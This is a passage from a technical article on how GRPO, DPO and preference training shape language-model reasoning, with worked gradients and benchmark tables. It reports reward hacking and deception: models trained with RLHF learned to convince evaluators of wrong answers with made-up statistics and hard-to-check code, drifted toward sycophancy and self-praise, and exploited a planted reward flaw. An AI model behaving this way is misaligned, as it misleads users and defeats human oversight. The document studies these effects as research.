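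- **Clipping.** GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has moved beyond a set limit, often 20%, from its value when the model sampled the answer.
- **The drift penalty.** If the run uses one, it pulls the model back towards the starting model whatever the rewards are.
- **Current probability.** The same push has little effect on a token that the model already writes 99% of the time, and much more on one that it writes 10% of the time.
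- **Shared parameters.** The same weights produce every token, so reinforcing one step also changes others, including steps in answers to different prompts.

A positive net push is therefore a good reason to expect a feature to become more common, but not a guarantee.

### Learning only from successes

Rejection fine-tuning is a simpler alternative. Developers sample answers, keep the correct ones and train the model to imitate them. In the group of eight, this method would keep two answers and train on every token of both. One of them contains the unsound shortcut, which the model would learn to copy. The method would discard the four wrong answers that also used the shortcut, so they would have no influence on training.

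In the ideal case, however, the two methods agree. For rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers drop out of the policy gradient, which becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J=P(R=1)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big|\,R=1\big]$$

Imitating correct answers moves the model in exactly the direction given by the second factor. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that rejection fine-tuning therefore follows the policy gradient when samples are fresh and unlimited and updates are very small. This agrees with the example, where five of the eight sampled answers used the shortcut but only one of the two correct ones did. A model that matched the correct answers perfectly would still use the shortcut 50% of the time, down from 62.5%.

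In practice the samples are few and training may reuse them, so the model also copies whatever else happened to be in the successful answers. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tested how much damage this can do. They took steps that usually led to wrong answers and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained to imitate these solutions did worse than the model that had generated the originals, and often wrote more such steps. Because the bad steps were added deliberately, the experiment shows that the problem is real but not how large it normally is. They also found that adding more self-generated correct solutions to a fixed set of problems made accuracy level off and, on GSM8K, eventually fall.

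### What DPO does to each token

DPO compares two answers directly. Recall that $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the change in an output's log-probability since training began. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta c\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

$$c=\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_l)-s_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)$$

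Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes up every token of the preferred answer $y_w$ and pushes down every token of the rejected answer $y_l$. The weight $c$ starts at 0.5. It falls to about 0.05 when $\beta$ times the gap between the two shifts reaches 3, and rises to about 0.95 when that product reaches −3. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

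The update resembles GRPO on a group of two, where the correct answer has an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. It also has the same weakness. Setlur and colleagues point out that contrasting whole answers raises the probability of mistakes in the preferred answer and lowers the probability of sound steps in the rejected one. If both answers open with identical text, the opposing changes to its probability cancel exactly. After the answers diverge, a sentence that appears in both has a different context in each, so the changes no longer cancel exactly.

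An output's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the shift can also be divided among them:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a perfectly trained model, each term multiplied by $\beta$ equals the token's reward plus the change in expected future reward, adjusted for the drift penalty. This is close to the ideal credit in the table above, even though DPO never receives a score for an individual token.

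They illustrated this with a summary of a post about a job interview, in which they changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. A model trained with DPO gave the altered words low scores and scored the rest roughly as before. This hand-picked example, from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, doesn't show that DPO can find the faulty step in a proof, and the researchers themselves call for larger studies.

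The mathematics also gives reason for doubt, because a comparison depends only on the two answers' total credit. Moving some credit from one step to the next leaves the totals unchanged, so one pair can't determine where in the chain the credit belongs. Any sensible division must come from how the network generalizes across many pairs. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) makes the related point that the accuracy of the token scores depends on the quality of the training data.

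### Why the preferred chain can become less likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even though every update includes an upward push on it. The reason is that the downward push on the rejected answer affects both. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small update, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

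The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. In a model with two parameters, where $g_w=(1,1)$ and $g_l=(3,0)$, the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by $2-3=-1$ and that of the rejected answer by $3-9=-6$. Both answers become less likely, but the gap between them grows by 5, so the loss falls.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They derived a similarity measure from the vectors that the model computes at each position. It has the same form as the expression above, with the sign reversed. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The more similar the two answers in each pair were on this measure, the more probability the preferred answers lost. With the least similar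 pairs, the preferred answers gained probability.

Two reasoning chains for the same problem often share notation, set-up and many correct steps. Lowering the probability of a sound step in the rejected chain can also lower the probability of a nearly identical step in the preferred one. But Razin and colleagues also ranked pairs by edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, and it did not predict the preferred answer's loss of probability. For chains that share long stretches of text, this loss depends on how similar the model's internal representations of them are.

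Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer even when the answers are single words. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, and the direction that separates them inside the model may have little to do with that shared meaning. The probability that the preferred answer loses must go to other answers. When the model is trained on two chains of reasoning, it may go to a third that nobody has judged.

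*From r to Q* offers a different explanation. For answers drawn from the starting model, the average shift $s_\theta$ equals minus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so any change to the model makes it negative. Developers often first train the model to imitate the preferred answers, which makes those answers typical of the starting model, so their probability should then fall. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, it fell when the model had first been trained this way and showed no clear trend otherwise. But Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models without this training, so imitation can't be the only cause.

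*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the decline on test data too. Some developers add a term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer's likelihood. Methods that sample during training have another safeguard, because if a bad third chain becomes likely, the model will soon produce it and receive a low score. Lambert suggests displacement may be one reason these methods can outperform basic DPO.

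### Correlation, causes and unsampled strategies

All these methods reinforce steps that correlate with reward, whether or not those steps cause success. Suppose that factorising an equation often leads to the right answer, and that the model tends to write "this simplifies nicely" afterwards. The phrase will be more common in correct answers, so GRPO will reinforce it overall. If the model continued many times from the point just before the phrase, sometimes with it and sometimes without, the updates to the phrase's probability at that point would average out to zero. But the answers in an ordinary group usually diverge early, so such comparisons are rare. Even with perfect averaging, the phrase would become more common because the model would factorise more often.

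Zhang proves a stronger result for cases where a hidden factor affects both the step and the outcome. Two situations can then produce identical records of text, actions and rewards, even when the step helps in one and harms in the other. This matters most for agents that use tools or browse the web, where the text may omit part of the situation. In a plain reasoning chain, the next token depends on the text so far, so researchers can return to the same point and resample, though this requires many more samples.

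Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a strategy that the model never samples, because that strategy never receives a reward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, 92% of groups of eight tries contain no correct answer and provide no signal. If a strategy appears once in a million answers, a run that samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts has a 45% chance of never producing it. DPO can get around this limit when the preferred chains come from elsewhere. For the open model Olmo 3, for instance, they came from a different model, Qwen3 32B.

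A strategy can also become more likely without being directly reinforced. Training may reinforce its components separately until the model begins to combine them, as Abdulsalam and colleagues observed in an artificial rewriting task.

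## Does training on human preferences improve reasoning?

Training on human preferences strengthens whatever tends to go with people's approval, including sound reasoning but also length, tone and layout. It could therefore improve a model's reasoning, leave it unchanged or make its mistakes harder to spot, and researchers have reported all three. Few of their experiments isolate the effect of human preferences, because they often used a language model or a simple program in place of human judges.

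### Early results

RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that it scored below GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, among them translation from French and DROP, a reading test whose questions call for counting, adding or comparing. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people ask. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective:

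$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the term. Adding this term reduced the losses considerably and worked better than raising the drift penalty $\beta$, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP.

A year later, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found almost no change in GPT-4, which averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because neither model had received the kind of training that produces long reasoning chains, and we can learn little about the steps behind an answer from a multiple-choice average.

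### What the preference stage adds in recent recipes

Two open recipes from the Allen Institute for AI give scores after each stage of training, which makes the effects of the stages easier to separate. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models that the institute pretrained itself, including "Think" versions that write long chains of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH and AIME 2025 both contain competition problems, but AIME's are harder.

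| Model | Test | After imitation | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
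| Olmo 3 Think 32B | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |

In the two smaller Tülu models, the preference stage accounts for most of the improvement on MATH after imitation training, 10.5 of 12.2 points at 8B and 8.6 of 9.3 at 70B. The largest model lost 3.5 points at that stage and gained 7.4 at the next. Olmo 3 improved on the harder test at both sizes, but the 7B model lost two points on MATH. The Olmo team found a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points across repeated MATH evaluations, so that loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also chose among checkpoints by their scores on its own test suite, so the published figures may be slightly too high.

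Hardly any of this preference data came from human judgement. For Tülu 3, a language model compared the outputs. The Olmo 3 Think team took one reasoning chain from Qwen3 32B and one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's chain as preferred without comparing the two. The scores are therefore good evidence that training on preference pairs can improve models' performance in mathematics, but they are weak evidence about how training on human preferences would have affected the same models.

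*Olmo 3* also reports that further imitation of Qwen3 32B's reasoning chains made the model worse, but chains from the same source helped when each was paired with a worse one. By that stage the model could gain little from copying good chains, but it could still learn from how they differed from bad ones. Reinforcement learning also improved the model more when it followed the preference stage than when it came straight after imitation.

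However, the preference stage lowered the 32B model's score from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 89.0. Running that last stage for longer raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, further, from 72.5 to 78.1, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges chat replies, from 74.2 to 69.1.

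### Convincing but wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with real evaluators, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reading and programming tasks to test whether RLHF makes a model's answers more correct or only makes people more likely to believe them.

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. It first learned to imitate existing arguments, then went through PPO with one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on such arguments. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and compare two models' replies.

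For programming, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. They had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This is a weak check of correctness, designed to imitate a hurried evaluator. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one human and another.

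People then spent 150 hours evaluating the outputs. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
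|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

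On reading questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's inventions more believable. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the original model's attempt failed the first one.

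In the reading examples, the model states its choice before arguing for it, so the argument can't have helped it choose. PPO was therefore making the justification more persuasive, which doesn't improve accuracy. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from PPO.

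### A challenge to the reading results

A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to extend this work and found serious faults in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training program cut each story to about 480 tokens and that the reward models never received the story. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to answer the question.

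In this setup, a model cannot learn the right answer to most questions, and a reward model that cannot see the story can only score how plausible an argument sounds. The starting model already chose answer B 88.5% of the time. In the critics' replication, the trained models settled on a single letter for about 98% of questions.

According to the critics, the original study's first author said the reward models were deliberately not given the story because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't had it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction.

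They then reran the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. This required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original setup had shown no gain.

Because the critics had changed several things at once, they also tested the new setup with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the gain. In their replication of the original, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this test it did not fall. The new model or the reasoning prompt must account for that difference, and the critics did not have the computing budget to find out which.

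Their evidence has gaps too. They reran only one of the three settings, and not the one that produced the 24.1-point rise. They also ran no human study, so it is unknown whether evaluators would find the corrected model's wrong answers more convincing than before. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a 384-token limit on output may have encouraged dense code, but they did not repeat that training.

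The original experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to attentive people if the reward cannot distinguish them from right ones. It is poor evidence about how often this happens when the model and the judge both have the information they need. The corrected run is more encouraging, since a reward model fitted to general human votes raised accuracy by 23 points. However, 49% is about what guessing between two options would give, and some of the gain may come from Llama 3.1 starting to use a reading ability it already had.

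### Thinking first, with only the response scored

In those experiments, the judge read everything the model wrote. Another approach lets the model think first and shows the judge only what follows. If $z$ is the thinking and $y$ the response, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward $r$ doesn't depend on the thinking $z$. But $z$ is part of the output, so whatever kind of thinking tends to come before well-liked responses still becomes more common.

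Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, called their version Thought Preference Optimization. They prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model eight times per instruction to write its thoughts and then a response. A judge model scored the responses. They used the outputs with the best and worst responses, thoughts included, as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. They repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each.

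The model needed feedback on its responses before its thoughts became useful. Before training, prompting it to think lowered its score on AlpacaEval from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the thinking model scored 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for a model that went through the same training without thoughts. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the thinking model scored 37.3% and the model without thoughts scored 33.0%.

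The training did not improve performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, the original model scored 79.2%, while the variant that did best on chat scored 70.6%. When Wu and colleagues asked for only a number, the original model scored 69.7%, the model trained without thoughts scored 51.3%, and the thinking models scored between 10.2% and 43.4%. Only 2.2% of the training instructions were mathematical, and they concluded that their setup didn't suit such tasks.

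Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, extended the idea with GRPO and a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. They first taught each model the format with about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it on about 7,500 real user requests. They also trained a counterpart to each thinking model with the same steps but no written reasoning. This comparison is the closest available to a controlled test of whether written reasoning helps a model satisfy human preferences.

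Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chat figure averages three benchmarks, one of which runs from −100 to 100, so it is not a percentage.

| Test | Original model | No thinking, after imitation | No thinking, after GRPO | Thinking, after imitation | Thinking, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat average | 10.1 | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 70.0 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
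| PopQA (facts, some obscure) | 36.4 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| MATH-500 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 50.6 | 40.6 | 45.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 13.3 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 75.6 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 72.3 | 57.1 |

Thinking added 8.2 points to the chat average. Among the knowledge benchmarks, it improved the score on PopQA and slightly lowered it on MMLU-Redux. On MATH-500, the model without thinking scored higher, 50.6 to 45.2.

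The MATH-500 row also shows why the starting point matters. Imitation lowered the score of the model without thinking by 16.4 points, and GRPO then raised it by 21.8, so most of the rise was recovery. The thinking model ended with the same score as the original model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither version got back to the original 74.6.

Bhaskar and colleagues also compared training on chat prompts scored by the reward model with training on mathematics problems scored by an answer check. Both runs began from the same thinking version of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, which scored 18.8 on MATH-500. Chat training raised this to 19.4 and mathematics training to 24.7, while a half-and-half mixture reached 24.0 and kept much of the improvement in chat. The runs differed in both their prompts and the source of their reward, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

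### Planning habits

To find out how GRPO had changed the thinking, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini list the traits of each model's plans and then judge which model showed each trait more strongly, across 1,024 prompts. Before GRPO, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections at once and work through them in order. Afterwards, it more often began by listing the request's constraints, then grouped related ideas before settling the details. It also revised earlier parts of the plan. When asked for a series of tweets, for example, it listed the requirements, planned the sequence and checked the plan against the requirements before replying.

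These are recognisable reasoning strategies, and nobody had scored them directly. It is unclear whether GRPO created them, because the model had already imitated Gemini's plans. Bhaskar and colleagues say they can't distinguish new habits from existing ones that became more frequent.

There is some evidence that the responses depend on the thinking. Forcing the 8-billion-parameter base version to stop before 128 tokens of thought lowered its chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, while encouraging it to go beyond 512 raised the average to 37.5. When the reward model scored the thinking along with the response, instead of the response alone, the average across all the main benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4, apparently because a reward model trained on finished replies is unreliable at scoring rough working.

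Language models assigned all the chat scores. A blind human comparison on 50 prompts also favored the thinking version, which won 31 times (62%). A split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time if each version were equally likely to win, so the comparison is too small to confirm the model judges' scores.

### What else preference scores reward

Length is the most thoroughly documented bias. Some judges favour longer responses, and a model trained on their scores writes more and more. Wu and colleagues saw responses grow by about 15% after a single round, even in the model without thoughts. Their remedy was to subtract a penalty from each score before choosing the pairs:

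$$s_i\leftarrow N(s_i)-\rho\,N(l_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of response $i$, $l_i$ is its length, and $N$ converts each to standard deviations above or below the average for that prompt. With $\rho=0.5$, a response that scores one standard deviation above average but is two standard deviations longer than average ends up with 0, the same as an average response. The correction kept lengths roughly steady, but it is crude because it also penalizes responses that are long for a good reason.

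The penalty applied only to the response, but the hidden thoughts still became 30% to 61% shorter over four rounds. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the thinking grew longer during training. A judge's preference for length therefore doesn't necessarily produce longer chains when the judge can't see them. When the judge scores the whole output, the rule from the previous section also applies to the chain. If longer chains tend to score higher, training lengthens them, whether or not the extra steps contribute to the answer.

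Evaluators are also biased toward confidence. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, and in their own reading task, evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete certainty. This bias could damage a model's chain of reasoning, because Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing doubt or turning back from an earlier approach had unusually large effects on the final answer. A judge who prefers assured prose would mark such sentences down, and the model would learn to leave them out. None of the experiments here measured whether that happens.

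Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters were also more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. If the user's question contains a mistaken belief, a reasoning chain that supports that belief can then receive a higher reward than one that corrects it. The result would resemble the shortcut chains that Zhang and colleagues produced with the Stanford professor's hint, but here the reward would favour following the hint.

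Hiding the thinking from the judge removes any direct reward for thoughts that merely look good, but the model can still use its thinking to plan a response that exploits the judge. Bhaskar and colleagues counted several response features that could do this, before and after GRPO. Responses grew by about 170 words with or without thinking. The model without thinking added more bullet points, while the thinking model's replies more often ended with an offer meant to keep the conversation going or included self-praise ("Here is a comprehensive response"), which rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without.

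They also planted a flaw in the reward, adding half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The thinking model learned to exploit the flaw sooner. After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of its responses and 19% of the other model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%.

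## What changes when the preferences compare right and wrong chains?

When developers label the pairs by checking answers, a correct answer is preferred to a wrong one even if it is written less well. The result of training then depends on how developers build the pairs: which chains they choose, how much of each chain they compare, and whether the chains come from the current model or an older one. Most of the experiments are in mathematics, and none relies on human judges.

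### Sampling, checking and pairing

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used a simple recipe that others have since built on. Each round on GSM8K had four steps:

1. The current model wrote 30 chains for each of about 7,500 training problems.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known one.
3. The program paired correct chains with wrong ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and skipped problems with no wrong chains. A human-written solution was available for problems the model never solved.
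4. The researchers trained the model on the resulting 55,000 to 60,000 pairs with a modified version of DPO. The new model then wrote the chains for the next round.

The starting model was Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for conversation. Its scores are low by current standards, but the comparisons between methods are still useful.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
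| Imitating human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| Imitating the model's own correct chains | 65.2 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term, one round | 73.1 |
| The same, two rounds | 78.0 |
| The same, three rounds | 81.1 |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6 |

Training the model to imitate correct chains made wrong chains more likely too, by nearly as much as the correct ones. The modified DPO made correct chains more likely and wrong ones less likely, which may be why it did so much better.

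Repeating the training also helped. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while a second round with chains from the improved model gave 78.0%. By the fourth round, training on the same problems added little.

The method also worked on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 86.7% over three rounds. This is mildly surprising, because a random guess among four options passes the check a quarter of the time, so some of the chains marked correct must have been nonsense. The number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 5,000 as the model gave fewer wrong answers.

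### A term that helped one model and hurt another

The modified loss for a pair is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred chain in tokens and $\alpha$, which Pang and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the new term. The term is simply the imitation loss for the correct chain. It counteracts DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely. Under plain DPO the correct GSM8K chains did lose probability, and with the term they gained it. On the harder MATH problems, plain DPO left accuracy at 12.4%, against 12.5% before training, while one round with the term raised it to 17.7%.

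Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found that their model improved less with the same term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that could write Python code, read the output and continue for up to six turns. Their loss excluded the Python interpreter's output, since the model hadn't generated it. Three rounds of training without the term raised GSM8K accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% and MATH from 46.1% to 51.2%. With the term, the model reached 81.7% and 49.5%.

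They suggest that the starting model had already imitated solutions from a set of 510,000 to problems from the same two sources, and that more imitation narrowed the range of chains it would write. To test this, they started again from a model with only 100 steps of imitation training. One round of plain preference training raised its GSM8K accuracy from 50.8% to 57.8%, and adding the term raised it to 61.0%. The term therefore seems to help a model that hasn't yet learned to write this kind of solution.

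That is probably only part of the explanation. Pang and colleagues also started from a model that had imitated its own correct chains, and plain DPO then scored 60.3%, while the version with the term scored 73.1%. Their model had seen far fewer solutions than Gemma had, but the size and number of updates may also matter. Xiong and colleagues saw reasoning collapse within a few training steps at a high learning rate, so they used a lower one, and their best models usually appeared within 600 updates. Pang and colleagues used a somewhat higher rate and allowed up to 5,000 updates, which gave plain DPO more time to lower the probability of the correct chains. Neither team varied all these settings together.

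The Gemma results suggest that developers can't decide whether to use the term by watching the probability of the preferred chains. In the third round, the average log-probability of those chains was −166 without the term and −126 with it, yet the model without it was more accurate. The rejected chains averaged −350 without the term and −222 with it, so the gap between right and wrong chains was much wider without it.

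Both studies support using wrong chains. Across four starting models, Xiong and colleagues' method beat rejection fine-tuning by 2.1 to 4.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 3.9 on MATH. Preference training mostly made the models more reliable, since with more than 16 attempts per problem they solved about the same share with or without it.

### Comparing one step at a time

Pairing whole chains leaves the credit assignment problem in place. Step-DPO, a method from 2024, compares only single steps. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the two options follow the same correct steps and differ only in the next one. The loss is ordinary DPO with a longer prompt:

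$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(xu,a_w)-s_\theta(xu,a_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $u$ is the correct work that follows it so far, $a_w$ is a correct next step, and $a_l$ is a wrong one.

In an invented problem, pens come in packs of three at $2 a pack, and Sam buys 12 pens with a $20 note. How much change does he get?

| Step | Correct chain | Wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs |
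| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 dollars | 4 × 3 = 12 dollars |
| 3 | 20 − 8 = 12 dollars | 20 − 12 = 8 dollars |

The only mistake is in step 2. Whole-chain DPO would also lower the probability of step 3 in the wrong chain, even though subtracting the cost from $20 is the right step. Step-DPO puts the question and step 1 in the prompt and compares "4 × 2 = 8 dollars" with "4 × 3 = 12 dollars", leaving step 3 out of the pair.

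Someone or something must first find the mistake, which checking the final answer can't do. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several sources of step labels, including stronger language models (which Step-DPO uses), tree search and trained step scorers. *Full-Step-DPO* uses a trained scorer to weight every step, not just the first wrong one.

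The gains from Step-DPO can be small on models that are already well tuned. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reran it on seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the original 10,000 training examples. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. The average gain was 3.0 points on 385 questions from Chinese university entrance exams, but individual results ranged from −0.5 to +9.6.

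The same paper adds a second stage that trains models to correct themselves. This time the wrong step stays in the prompt. In the pen example, the model has written "4 × 3 = 12 dollars". The preferred continuation flags the error and corrects it to "4 × 2 = 8 dollars", while the rejected one continues with "20 − 12 = 8 dollars". After both stages, models gained an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K over their starting versions, or 1.4 and 0.9 when GPT-4o explained the errors. These are modest improvements over Step-DPO, and some of the difference may come from the additional training.

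### What wrong chains expose

Setlur and colleagues found the bad steps without a stronger model to judge them. They had the model continue a wrong chain several times from the end of each step and checked how often it reached the right answer. The first step with the lowest chance of success marks where the chain went wrong. They measured this as the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds, so a step from which 20% of continuations succeed scores about 67%. They cut the wrong chain off after the bad step and paired it with a correct solution.

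Unlike in Step-DPO, the two chains in a pair need not begin with the same steps. The researchers also proved that if the chains do share a beginning and are sampled in the right way, DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as reinforcement learning that weights each step by its credit. Their practical method approximates this.

Correct chains can contain bad steps too. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. The model's chain correctly concludes that she still needs $5, but halfway through it states that the total she needs is 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, a figure it never uses. On another problem, a similar step might lead the model to a wrong answer, and its chance of success would drop just after that step. Pairs built from wrong chains can therefore teach the model to drop a habit that correct chains alone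 would reinforce. Training on such pairs improved accuracy by more than 6% in a model that had learned from deliberately planted bad steps.

The eightfold efficiency gain in the paper's title refers to the number of synthetic training problems. The baseline, a model trained to imitate solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, would have needed about eight times as many problems to match the accuracy of step-level preference training. Rejection fine-tuning on the model's own correct chains gave a twofold gain over the same baseline.

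An eightfold increase in data improves accuracy less than one might expect. In the curves that Setlur and colleagues fitted to the baseline, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data would cut errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also excludes the compute needed to generate the extra continuations.

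Plain DPO on arbitrary pairs of right and wrong chains did no better than the baseline, which fits Pang and colleagues' first-round result. *GPO* (2025), a later method that focuses on critical steps, also improved on standard DPO by 1 to 7 points on each of seven scores.

The approach depends on the model failing after a bad step. If it has memorised the training problems, it may reach the right answer anyway, which makes the step look harmless or even useful. Setlur and colleagues showed this with an artificial path-finding task. Preference training greatly reduced errors in a lightly trained model, but did not reduce them in one that had imitated the training data for too long.

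### Longer chains, plans and searches

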